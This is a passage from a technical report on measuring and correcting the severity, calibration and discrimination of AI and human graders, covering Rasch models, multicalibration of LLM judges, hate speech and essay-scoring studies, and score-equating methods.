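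Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured how well confidence separated correct from incorrect answers in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it, with at least 10,000 trials per task. Their M-ratios ranged from about .65 to .90. Type 2 AUC mostly tracked d′, with a rank correlation of .9 over the nine combinations of model and task. The two measures gave opposite rankings in one comparison, where DeepSeek's confidence on the sentiment task had a higher type 2 AUC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral's on the speech-or-writing task.

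The type 2 AUC is still more useful to a team deciding which verdicts to send for review, because it measures how well the confidence ratings will sort those verdicts. The M-ratio helps explain a poor type 2 AUC. If the M-ratio is well below 1, a better way of asking for confidence might help, but a grader with an M-ratio near 1 needs better evidence.

Meta-d′ is defined only for tasks with two possible answers, such as "flawed" and "sound", so it has no natural meaning for open-ended answers or marks out of five. Researchers sometimes relabel open-ended answers as correct or incorrect and calculate it anyway, but Cacioli shows that both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence. This forces the M-ratio close to 1, whatever the model's confidence. The M-ratio is also undefined when d′ is zero and unstable when d′ is small.

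The measure has weaknesses even for two-answer tasks. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on human data and found none satisfactory in every respect. Many depended strongly on task performance, and most gave inconsistent results when the same people took the test again. One alternative divides the observed type 2 AUC by the value that signal detection theory predicts from the grader's d′ and threshold. Another subtracts d′ from meta-d′, but *Measuring metacognitive performance* finds that this difference depends much more on task performance than the ratio does.

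For open-ended answers, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether answers are right that confidence removes:

I(correct; confidence)/H(correct)

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the table for A, verdicts with a stated confidence of .98 are right 90% of the time and those with .80 are right 65% of the time. Knowing which group a verdict is in removes only about 9% of the uncertainty about whether it is right. The measure doesn't require normal distributions or a two-way choice, though it doesn't correct for task ability in the way that the M-ratio does.

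Cacioli applied it to four small open models and found values from .15 to .30 on trivia questions. An earlier version of the paper ranked Mistral-7B-Instruct first, but the automatic scorer had missed many correct answers embedded in longer sentences. With better labels, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its score fell from .33 to .21, which placed it third of the four. Wrong reference labels can therefore make confidence look informative when it partly tracks the scorer's mistakes. The answers from three of the models came from Cacioli's temperature study, so the same fault may affect the figures there.

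### Correcting confidence by subgroup

A grader can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular kinds of item. Suppose a judge in pairwise comparisons is 70% confident in each choice, and people agree with 80% of its choices when it picks the shorter answer and 60% when it picks the longer one. If the two cases are equally common, the 70% is right on average, so neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression will change it, even though the judge is overconfident when it picks the longer answer.

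*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) describes a correction for such errors based on multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be right within many groups at once. The correction takes as input the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers' texts differ. It uses human preference labels to find kinds of comparison in which the confidence is too high or too low, and adjusts the confidence for those comparisons. The team can also specify groups, such as comparisons in which the first answer is longer.

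To measure calibration error without bins, the researchers sorted items by stated probability, kept a running total of outcome minus probability, and took the range of that total. For A's 200 items, the total climbs to 10.8 and returns to zero, so the range is 10.8, or .054 per item. They calculated this error for groups defined by the answers' order, their relative length and whether they came from the judge's own model family, and reported the largest error for each type of group.

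On five sets of human preferences, the correction reduced the median error by about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. It did better than a single overall mapping in all 14 cases, and specifying the groups reduced the errors further. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The results were weaker with little data, and the remaining error for order was 13.4% on the smallest set, which had 709 comparisons, compared with 2.8% on a set of 73,900.

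The gain in accuracy makes it harder to compare people with models fairly. This correction also uses the text of the answers, so unlike Platt scaling, it can reorder a grader's items. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what the correction learned about human preferences rather than from the judge. The corrected judge is in effect a new grader, so a fair test would apply the same correction to human reviewers' ratings, fitted on the same labelled comparisons. If the people who labelled those comparisons also favoured long answers for poor reasons, the correction would preserve that preference.

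## Estimating severity on graded scales with many-facet Rasch models

ROC curves, matched thresholds and recalibration all need reference labels, but many grading tasks have none. If H and A mark essays for clarity on a scale from 1 to 5, for example, there are no correct marks to check theirs against. Their marks can still show which grader is stricter, as long as both have marked some of the same essays. The standard tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989. Researchers now use it widely for examinations and other work marked by people.

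### The model and its four terms

A facet is anything that can push a mark up or down, such as the item, the criterion or the grader. The model gives the odds that a grader awards mark k instead of the mark just below it:

log[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = θ(item) − δ(criterion) − α(grader) − τ(k)

The logarithm is natural, and its unit is the logit. The four terms are:

- θ, the quality of the item.
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion. It is high if even good essays tend to get low marks on that criterion.
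- α, the severity of the grader. Here a higher α means a stricter grader.
- τ(k), the threshold for the step from mark k − 1 to mark k. Where the other three terms add up to τ(k), the grader is equally likely to give either mark.

Severity on a graded scale corresponds to the threshold for yes-or-no flags. In the literature, "item" often means the criterion, and the thing being graded is called a "person" or "subject".

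A tends not to flag flaws, so it is the more lenient grader when marking quality. Suppose H has a severity of 0.5 and A has a severity of −0.5, and the thresholds for marks 2 to 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For an essay where θ − δ is 0.5, H's log odds of a 4 over a 3 are 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, and A's are 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The odds are 0.61 for H and 1.65 for A. The 1-logit difference in severity multiplies the odds of the higher mark by e, or about 2.7, at every step. Combining the odds from all the steps gives the probability of each mark.

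| Grader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | .054 | .244 | .403 | .244 | .054 | 3.0 |
| A | .005 | .057 | .257 | .424 | .257 | 3.9 |

On this essay, the difference in severity amounts to almost a whole mark. On an excellent essay, where θ − δ is 3.5, H would average 4.8 and A 4.9, because neither can give more than 5. Subtracting 0.9 from all of A's marks would therefore penalise the best essays. The Rasch model avoids this by making the correction in logits.

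### Overlap, the zero point and anchoring

If H marks 100 essays and A marks a different 100, A's higher average could mean that A is more lenient or that A's essays were better. The formula contains only the difference θ − α, so adding the same number to A's severity and to the quality of all A's essays leaves every probability unchanged. Collecting more essays would not settle the question if H and A still marked different ones.

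Graders can mark different items as long as a chain of shared items connects them. With 50 shared essays of middling quality, each marked once by H and once by A on a single criterion, the standard error of their difference in severity would be about 0.2 logits. If B shared 50 essays with A and none with H, H and B would have to be compared through A, with a standard error of about 0.3 logits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five graders per item. They add that repeated marking is not enough if one group of graders works on items that nobody outside the group sees.

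Even with full overlap, adding the same constant to every θ and every α leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, usually the average severity of the panel. If the panel is only H and A, their severities are then 0.5 and −0.5. If a third grader joins who is 1 logit more lenient than A, H's severity becomes 1.0 and A's becomes 0, although neither has changed how they grade. Only differences between graders can be compared across panels.

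A team can compare language models with people by anchoring the scale to the human marks. It first fits the Rasch model to the human marks alone. It then fixes the item qualities and criterion difficulties at those estimates, and fits only the language models' severities and thresholds to the language models' marks. Each language model's severity is its distance from the human zero point. A language model that disagrees with people about which items are good cannot shift the anchored scale, so its disagreement shows up as poor fit.

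### Nine language models on a human hate speech scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies this procedure to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, including how negative it was, whether it dehumanised a group or called for genocide, and whether it was hate speech. A higher answer means more hateful, so θ is the comment's hatefulness, and a grader with a high α is reluctant to call a comment hateful. Such a grader is severe in the model's terms, though many moderators would say lenient.

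Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions about 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. All nine had a lower severity than the median person, which means they were readier to call comments hateful. Their severities ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, a gap of 1.09 logits. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were therefore three times GPT-5.4's.

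In a larger group of 33 language models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to flag less readily (r = .52), which brought them closer to people. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest newer training methods, the spread of reasoning models and better judgment of nuance as possible causes, but the correlation can't show which of these is responsible.

The researchers also fitted the Rasch model to the nine language models' answers on 5,990 comments, with no human anchors. The resulting order of the comments was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of .916, but the positions of the questions changed more. The questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lie fairly close together at the top of the human scale. They were much further apart on the language models' scale, because the models answered yes to the most serious descriptions only for much more extreme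 comments. "Is this hate speech?" became easier to answer with yes. A team could use either scale to rank comments, but a team that removes every comment above a fixed score could not swap one scale for the other, since the same score would stand for different content.

### Severity that changes with the question, the order or the target

A grader's overall severity is an average, so it can hide that the grader is harsh in some cases and lenient in others. Psychometricians call it differential rater functioning when a grader's severity changes between groups of items or sets of conditions. They detect it by adding a term to the model for each combination of grader and group, or by estimating the grader's severity separately under each condition.

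Sachdeva and Boudol first added a term for each of the 90 combinations of language model and question. A positive value means that the language model was less likely to give a hateful answer to that question than its overall severity predicted. They report 30 terms as significant at p < .1, but about nine of 90 would pass that threshold by chance, so some of the 30 may not be real. The joint test is much stronger (χ² = 500 on 90 degrees of freedom) and clearly shows that the language models' severity varies between questions. All nine language models were more likely than expected to label comments as hate speech, and most were less likely than expected to find dehumanisation, violence or genocide.

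One comment, for example, used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. Sixty-five percent of the human annotators considered it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine language models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of each group found it violent, but 75% of the people and only one of the nine models said that it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the models read the severe questions literally but apply the general label to almost any negative language near the name of a group. They suspect that safety training is the cause, but the study did not test this.

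Reordering the questions to put genocide first and sentiment last also raised severity significantly for four of the nine language models, those with the lowest capability scores. The odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. For GPT-OSS, that is a shift of 0.61 logits, enough to move it from −0.76 to about where GPT-5.4 stood with the original order. Asking the questions one at a time left Claude Opus 4.6 at −0.49 but moved MiniMax from −0.40 to −1.03. A severity estimate, like a flagging threshold, therefore applies to a language model with a particular prompt.

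In the diabetes study described earlier, Baek and colleagues found that the rubric shifted the four graders' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100, depending on the grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* audits essay scoring for both severity and instability between versions of a model.

Finally, Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether severity depended on the group that a comment targeted. The effect was significant for 82 of 126 combinations of language model and target. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models' ratings were generally lower than predicted and the less capable models' ratings were higher. Because these differences are measured against the human scale, they could come from bias in the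 language models, the annotators, or both. Earlier work on the same corpus found that annotators rate comments differently when the target is a group they identify with.

### Thresholds in the wrong order

The thresholds τ(k) show whether graders use all the categories on the scale. They should rise from one step to the next. Suppose the threshold for a 3 is 0.5 and the threshold for a 4 is −0.5. Once an item is good enough that a 3 is more likely than a 2, a 4 is already more likely than a 3, so 3 is not the most likely mark at any level of quality. Psychometricians call such thresholds disordered.

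The thresholds estimated from the language models' answers alone were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. Insult and status each had one step out of order, and the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no overall order. Yet the language models agreed closely on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .758 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce). These results are compatible because, if every grader jumps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at about the same point, agreement is high but the middle categories carry little information.

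Sachdeva and Boudol list this inconsistent use of categories among the differences between language models and people, but the human data had a similar problem. To get a usable human scale, they had reduced the answers on dehumanisation, violence and genocide to two categories, and those on humiliation to three. On humiliation, the language models' five categories were in order. The disorder is better evidence against using five categories for questions such as "does this comment call for genocide?" than of a fault peculiar to language models. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring categories and fit the Rasch model again.

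The spacing of the thresholds also reveals graders who avoid the ends of the scale. If H's thresholds in the essay example were twice as far apart, at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the share of 1s and 5s on the same essay would fall from 11% to 2%. Detecting this requires a separate set of thresholds for each grader, which takes many more marks per grader to estimate than a single severity does.

### Correcting human marks, and comparing people with models

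Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected human marks with a version of the model that has separate thresholds for each rater. In their data, 15 trained raters had marked summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 language model set-ups, human writers, and the first three sentences of each article. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

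On raw averages, the T5 model ranked first among the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw marks misrepresented the systems because some had harsher graders than others.

The case for that conclusion is weaker than the change in ranking suggests. Most of the graders marked all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a harsh grader would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Something other than simple severity must have changed the order, possibly the zero point. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each of the 19 sources because they could not estimate a single model with the source as an extra facet. Each fit has its own zero and its own severity for every grader. Unless the fits are put on a common scale,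 a higher average θ for one system may not mean better summaries. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept, and it shows how to find graders like Rater 10.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, also fitted separate models to grades of 1,600 news summaries, one for eight people and one for 17 small open language models. Higher severity again means a stricter grader. Because the two fits have separate zeros, we can't tell from them whether people or language models were stricter overall. Cong and colleagues instead compared the two groups' estimates of summary quality, which had a rank correlation of .371. The correlation rose to .688 when they included only the three expert annotators and the seven largest language models.

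They then asked whether people and language models had trouble with the same summaries. For each summary and criterion, they averaged how far the graders' marks were from the marks that the fitted model predicted. This measure of difficulty correlated at only .089 between people and language models, and at only .092 for the experts and larger models. These correlations probably understate the overlap, because each average is based on only a few marks and is therefore noisy, which pulls a correlation towards zero. The differences between criteria are more reliable. Checking a summary's facts against the article was harder for the language models, while judging its coherence was harder for people. When the researchers counted a case as hard if it was above the group's median difficulty, 75% of the factual judgments were hard for the language models and 51% were hard for people.

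*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) puts human and machine graders on one scale. GPT-4, three people and an older machine learning system trained on human marks each scored teachers' comments on classroom videos as 0 or 1. Higher values of the study's "severity" term mean a more lenient grader, despite the name. GPT-4 was the most lenient on both tasks, at 0.93 for comments on what students were thinking and 5.19 for comments on how the teacher responded to them. The older system was the strictest, at −0.37 and −1.60, and the people were in between.

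GPT-4's value of 5.19 is extreme. One of the three people had a value of −0.69 on the same task, so a comment with a 50% chance of credit from that person had a 99.7% chance from GPT-4. If a grader gives credit to nearly everything, correcting for severity cannot recover the differences between good and bad answers.

These studies don't support a general rule about whether people or language models are stricter. GPT-4 graded teachers leniently, while the nine models judged comments harshly. The conference paper *Judging the Judges* found that a language model's overall severity on English essays matched the human expert's.

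### What the marks alone cannot show

The Rasch model measures strictness relative to other graders. If H is 1 logit stricter than A, H may be too harsh, A may be too soft, or both may be wrong in the same direction. Anchoring to human marks makes human graders the standard without showing that their marks are right.

An error that all the graders share is even harder to detect. Suppose H, A and B all overrate fluent essays by 1 logit. The log odds for each fluent essay become (θ + 1) − δ − α − τ(k), which is what the formula gives for an essay that is truly 1 logit better, so the fit is perfect even though the quality estimates are wrong. Panels of language models are especially prone to shared errors. In the hate speech study, the nine models agreed with one another on the hate speech question almost as closely as on any other (alpha of .861), but their agreement with the median human answer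 was lowest on that question.

The model also assumes that a grader's severity stays the same. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note that human severity can drift and needs monitoring. They also cite evaluation frameworks that treat an automated grader as one more rater, whose severity needs the same checks. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) add terms for two effects of grading order. Graders may mark an essay differently after a very good one, and may discriminate less well between essays as they tire. A language model that starts a new conversation for each item isn't influenced by the previous essay, but a provider's update can suddenly change its severity.

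The most important assumption for comparing graders is that they all discriminate equally well. In the formula, an extra logit of quality raises every grader's log odds by 1. B has a higher d′ than H when both flag flaws, but the Rasch model has no term that could represent a similar advantage on a graded scale.

The assumption can also distort the severity estimates. Suppose two graders both pass half the essays with a quality of 0, but each logit of quality raises the log odds of a pass by 1 for the first grader and by 2 for the second. At a quality of 1, the first grader passes 73% of essays and the second passes 88%. At a quality of −1, the first passes 27% and the second passes 12%. The second grader, who discriminates better, would therefore look lenient on a set of mostly good essays and strict on a set of mostly poor ones.

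Fit statistics can help identify graders whose marks vary more or less than the Rasch model predicts. For each grader, software divides the squared differences between actual and expected marks by their predicted size. The result should be about 1. An erratic grader scores well above 1. An unusually discriminating grader scores below 1, so a superior grader can appear in the output as a misfit.

### Misfit as a finding, or discrimination as a parameter

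Psychometricians disagree about how to handle misfit between the data and the model. In the Rasch tradition, which Sachdeva and Boudol follow, the data have to fit the model. If they don't, the analyst looks for a badly worded question, a confused grader or a poorly defined quality, and fixes that instead of changing the model. The benefit is that severity means the same thing on every set of items. If H is 1 logit stricter than A on weak essays, H is also 1 logit stricter on strong ones.

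Other researchers give each grader its own discrimination:

log[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = φ(grader) × [θ(item) − δ(criterion) − α(grader) − τ(k)]

Mignemi and colleagues argue that equal consistency is often unrealistic, and their model splits discrimination into one part for the grader and one for the criterion. (In their notation, higher severity again means stricter grading.) With φ in the model, noisy graders have less influence on the quality estimates. But severity no longer has the same effect everywhere, because the difference between two graders depends on the quality of the item.

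If the team wants to remove differences in strictness from a set of marks, the plain Rasch model with a check of the fit statistics is simpler and needs less data. If it wants to know which grader discriminates better, it needs a model that estimates φ, because the plain model leaves discrimination out. Without reference labels, though, φ measures how well a grader tracks the panel's shared view of quality, so it needs careful interpretation. If H and A both reward length and B does not, B can look like the noisy grader because H and A agree with each other.

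*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a related model, the graded response model, to seven language models. Choi and colleagues fit a separate discrimination for each of several prompts that differ only in typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. They write discrimination as α, the symbol that Sachdeva and Boudol use for severity. No judge was both consistent across prompts and precise on every criterion. To check consistency, they measured how much the estimated quality varied among items that had received the same mark, and compared this variation between prompts. For fluency in news summaries, the standard deviation of this measure across prompts was 6% of its average for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o-mini.

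Choi and colleagues also point out that thresholds and discriminations are not comparable when judges use different numbers of marks. For example, a judge that uses all five marks has four thresholds, but one that uses only 3, 4 and 5 has two. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the judges' estimates of item quality, and suggest that a shift in those estimates can reveal a judge that is more lenient than people. That is doubtful when the model is fitted to each judge separately. If a judge gave every item exactly one mark more, its quality estimates would stay the same because the thresholds would shift to account for the difference.

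The signal detection model offers another way to separate discrimination from severity. Suppose each essay truly deserves one of the five marks, and number these categories η from 0 to 4. A grader forms a noisy impression of the category and compares it with four personal thresholds:

P(mark k or lower) = Φ(c(grader, k) − d(grader) × η)

Here d is the distance between the grader's average impressions of neighbouring categories, in standard deviations, and each c is one of the grader's thresholds. A strict grader has high thresholds, and a grader who avoids the ends of the scale has outer thresholds that are far apart. With only two categories, this is the model from the start of the report, and d is d′.

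Nobody observes the true category, so the analyst has to infer it from the pattern of marks. Two graders who flag flaws produce four combinations of flags, which give three independent proportions. These are too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the share of flawed items and each grader's true-positive and false-positive rates. With three graders there are seven proportions and seven unknowns, so the rates for H, A and B could in principle be estimated without any reference labels. This works only if the graders' errors are independent once the true category is known. If H and A make the same mistakes, the estimates will overstate their accuracy and understate B's.

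Treating the deserved mark as a separate quantity also helps with repeated marking. The plain Rasch model counts every mark as new evidence about quality. If 100 calls to a language model marked one essay on one criterion, the stated uncertainty about the writer's ability would shrink almost to nothing, even though all the calls read the same essay. Hierarchical rater models first estimate the mark the essay deserves, then treat it as a single piece of evidence about the writer's ability. Mignemi and colleagues address the same problem by adding a term for each combination of subject and criterion.

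### The Bayesian autograder framework

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, approach severity through regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model a mark from 1 to 10 as a hidden continuous score that a set of cutpoints divides into ten categories. With one person and one autograder (a language model that grades), the hidden score is centred on

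β₀ + β₁X

where X is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the person. A positive β₁ means that the autograder gives higher marks, so the sign is the reverse of the one in the Rasch formula. The full difference between the two graders is 2β₁.

Regression lets a team include other factors that might affect the marks. A term for the system that wrote each response lets one analysis compare both the systems and the graders. A term for each pairing of grader and system can reveal a language model that favours its own answers, and a term for length can reveal a preference for long answers. With several graders of each kind, a hierarchical version estimates the average severity of people and of language models, and how far each grader differs from their group's average. The estimates for graders who gave few marks also draw on data from the rest of their group.

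The framework can also show why graders disagree. In one example, most of the disagreement came from people giving higher marks than the autograders. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which looks like a complete failure to agree, but it was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's average tendency from the fitted model and simulated the marks again. All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but aren't evidence of how real autograders behave.

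The basic version shares the Rasch model's main limitation of giving every grader the same cutpoints and discrimination. In the examples, "item" means a question, and the regression, unlike the Rasch model, has no term for the quality of each response. It therefore treats two graders' marks for the same response as unrelated, which loses the benefit of having both graders mark the same work and tends to make the difference between them look smaller. Adding a term for each response would fix this and bring the regression close to a Bayesian Rasch model.

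Dubois and colleagues suggest treating two graders as practically equivalent if the whole credible interval for the grader coefficient lies between −0.18 and 0.18. With their coding, the coefficient is half the difference between the graders, so this rule would accept a gap of up to 0.36 logits, or odds that differ by a factor of 1.4. Applying the limits to the full difference, 2β₁, would be stricter and closer to what they seem to have intended.

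The sign and meaning of the grader term vary enough between studies to reverse a conclusion.

| Study | Symbol or name | Meaning of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and Boudol | α | Slower to call a comment hateful |
| Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish | ρ | Stricter |
| Cong and colleagues | ρ | Stricter |
| Mignemi and colleagues | β | Stricter |
| Yang and colleagues | "Severity" | More lenient |
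| Dubois and colleagues | β₁ | Higher marks, so more lenient |
| Choi and colleagues | α | Better discrimination, not severity |

A quick way to check the direction of the severity scale is to compare two graders' raw averages on items both marked. If the grader with the higher average also has the higher estimate, higher estimates mean more generous grading.

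## Converting one grader's scores to another's scale

Severity estimates show which grader is stricter, but a team often needs to restate A's mark for an essay on H's scale. A many-facet Rasch model can do this in logits. Simpler methods convert the marks directly and need only an anchor set of essays that both graders have marked. Unlike a mapping from scores to probabilities, these methods don't need reference labels, because they use H's marks as the target, whether or not those marks are right.

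### Four ways to convert a mark

Suppose H and A mark the same essays from 0 to 1,000. H's marks have a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 180. A's marks are higher on average and less spread out, with a mean of 680 and a standard deviation of 120. The correlation between their marks is .5. We write x for a mark from A, μ for a mean, σ for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation.

A mean offset adds the difference between the two averages to every mark:

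x + μ_H − μ_A

An 800 from A becomes 720. This corrects A's overall leniency but leaves its marks as bunched as before.

Linear equating also matches the spread:

μ_H + (σ_H/σ_A)(x − μ_A)

A score of 800 from A is one standard deviation above A's mean, so it becomes 780, which is one standard deviation above H's mean. A linear conversion like this can produce scores outside the scale. For example, a 960 from A would become 1,020.

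Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the share of anchor essays that A marks at x or below, and let G be the same function for H. The converted mark is

G⁻¹[F(x)]

If A gives 84% of the essays 800 or less, an 800 from A converts to the H mark that 84% of the essays score at or below. With normal distributions this is again 780, but the conversion may not be a straight line where one grader bunches marks and the other doesn't. Moses (2025) notes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that the usual version matches the highest scores on the two scales, so converted marks stay within range.

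Regression gives the best straight-line prediction of H's mark:

μ_H + ρ(σ_H/σ_A)(x − μ_A)

With a correlation of .5, it moves only half as far from the mean as linear equating does, so an 800 becomes 690.

None of these conversions reverses the order of A's essays, so none improves A's discrimination. The table compares the results, assuming normal distributions. The error is the root mean square difference between H's mark and the converted mark.

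| Conversion | An 800 from A becomes | Standard deviation of converted marks | Error for one essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 120 | 178 |
| Mean offset | 720 | 120 | 159 |
| Linear or equipercentile equating | 780 | 180 | 180 |
| Regression | 690 | 90 | 156 |

### Equating versus prediction

Equating has the largest error in the table, slightly larger than leaving A's marks alone. This isn't a fault in the calculation. After linear equating, the converted marks have the same standard deviation as H's marks and a correlation of ρ with them, so the variance of the difference is

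σ_H² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_H² = 2σ_H²(1 − ρ)

For regression, the error variance is σ_H²(1 − ρ²), the lowest any straight-line conversion can achieve. Moses (2014), in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, compares the two methods' errors over the full range of correlations. At a correlation of .5, equating predicts individual marks no better than giving every essay H's average. At .8, the two methods perform almost equally well: compared with using H's average, equating cuts the error by 37% and regression by 40%.

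Equating is the right choice when the converted marks need to have the same overall distribution as H's marks. Suppose essays that score 780 or more win a prize. Using H's marks, 16% of essays would win. Using A's marks, 16% would also win after equating, but only 2% would win after regression, because regression pulls nearly all marks towards 600. A team that merges both graders' marks into one list, or applies H's cut-offs to A's marks, should equate.

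Regression is the right choice for predicting what H would have given a particular essay, for example to fill in a missing mark. H's average mark for essays that get 800 from A is 690, so the equated mark of 780 would be too high by 90 points on average. But regression only works in one direction. Predicting A's mark from an H mark of 690 gives 710, not 800, whereas equating converts 780 back to 800.

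Neither equating nor regression is automatically right for comparing two AI systems' average marks. If A's averages for the two systems differ by 60 points, equating converts the gap to 90 and regression to 45. The regression figure is usually too small because regression allows for the noise in single marks, most of which disappears when marks are averaged over hundreds of essays. If enough systems have human marks, the team can fit the conversion to the systems' averages instead.

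Psychometricians reserve the word "equating" for alternate forms of one test, which should measure the same thing equally reliably and leave test takers indifferent as to which form they get. Writers would care whether H or a much noisier grader on the same scale marked their work, because a weak writer is more likely to pass by luck with the noisier one. Moses reports a rule of thumb that two tests should correlate at .866 or more before anyone aligns their scales and uses a converted score in place of a real one. At .866, predicting one score from the other by regression halves the error of predicting the average for everyone. Human and model marks for essays often correlate well below .866.

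### Min-max scaling and z-scores

Teams without an anchor set often rescale each grader's marks separately. Min-max scaling sets a grader's lowest mark to 0 and the highest to 1:

(x − minimum)/(maximum − minimum)

Suppose A's marks for a batch run from 500 to 900, so that a 700 becomes .50. If someone adds a blank submission and A gives it 0, the same 700 becomes .78, although neither the essay nor A's opinion of it has changed. The lowest and highest marks in the batch affect every scaled mark. Batch size also matters, because larger batches tend to contain more extreme essays. For normally distributed marks, the range averages about 5 standard deviations in a batch of 100 and 6.5 in a batch of 1,000.

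A z-score is a score minus the grader's mean, divided by the grader's standard deviation, so a single odd essay matters less. If H and A marked the same essays, comparing z-scores is the same as linear equating. If they marked different essays, z-scoring erases real differences between the batches, just as subtracting each grader's average does. For example, if H marks an advanced class that deserves an average of 700 and A marks a beginners' class that deserves 500, both classes get an average z-score of 0. Z-scoring also erases differences in spread. If the beginners' essays are so alike that their marks have a standard deviation of 30, while the advanced class's marks have a standard deviation of 180, a beginner 30 points above the class average gets the same z-score as an advanced student 180 points above theirs.

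Testing programmes have the same problem when different groups take different test forms, because a gap in scores could reflect ability or difficulty. The *equate Package Vignette*, the documentation for an R package, describes the standard solution, an anchor test that both groups take. In grading, another grader, B, can serve the same purpose if B has marked both classes. The team can then use the beginners' work to convert A's marks to B's scale, and the advanced class's work to convert B's marks to H's scale. This works only if each conversion would also hold for the other class.

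### Severity and correlation among 12 essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the largest test of these conversions on language models, covering 2,377 essays and 12 models from four providers. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's ENEM school examination. These are marked from 0 to 1,000, the sum of five criteria each scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The other 1,400 essays were in English, and two trained raters marked each one separately. Each model marked every essay in its sets at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

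On the Portuguese essays, the models' average marks spanned 219 points, from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet every model's correlation with the human marks was between .47 and .56, and the correlations for these two were .50 and .53. A team that chose a grader by correlation would have had little reason to prefer either, but switching between them would change the average essay's mark by more than one 40-point step on every criterion.

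On the English essays, the two trained raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15 to 33%. This compares the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people, so standard deviations are a fairer measure. By that measure, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the trained raters. One pair of raters per essay set gives only a rough estimate of how much people differ, but the models varied much more in all four sets.

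The human marks for the Portuguese essays are a weak reference. They come from public websites where students submit practice essays for correction, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. The websites' graders may have been generous, so a model that gives lower marks isn't necessarily too strict. The 219-point spread is unaffected because it compares the models with one another. Noise in the human marks also lowers the correlations. The English essays had a second trained rater, whose agreement with the first indicates what is achievable. The best models had correlations of .51 to .69 with the first rater, compared with .62 to .77 for the second rater.

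Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for differences this large changes which model looks best. Sunkavalli estimated each model's offset on half the essays, corrected its marks on the other half, and ranked the models by quadratically weighted kappa with and without the correction. This measure penalises large disagreements more heavily and, unlike correlation, tends to fall when a grader's average is off. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places, but the largest reversal was .029 and chance alone could have produced one of up to .107, so the swaps are not reliable evidence that correcting severity changes the ranking. The test could have missed reversals smaller than about .11, which is more than the .031 gap between the first and fifth models.

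### How well conversion worked on the essays

After the main study, Sunkavalli fitted conversions to 100 anchor essays and tested them on 400 others, repeating this with 200 random splits. The errors are averages over the models, in points out of 1,000.

| Conversion | Error on held-out essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear equating, as reported | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 |

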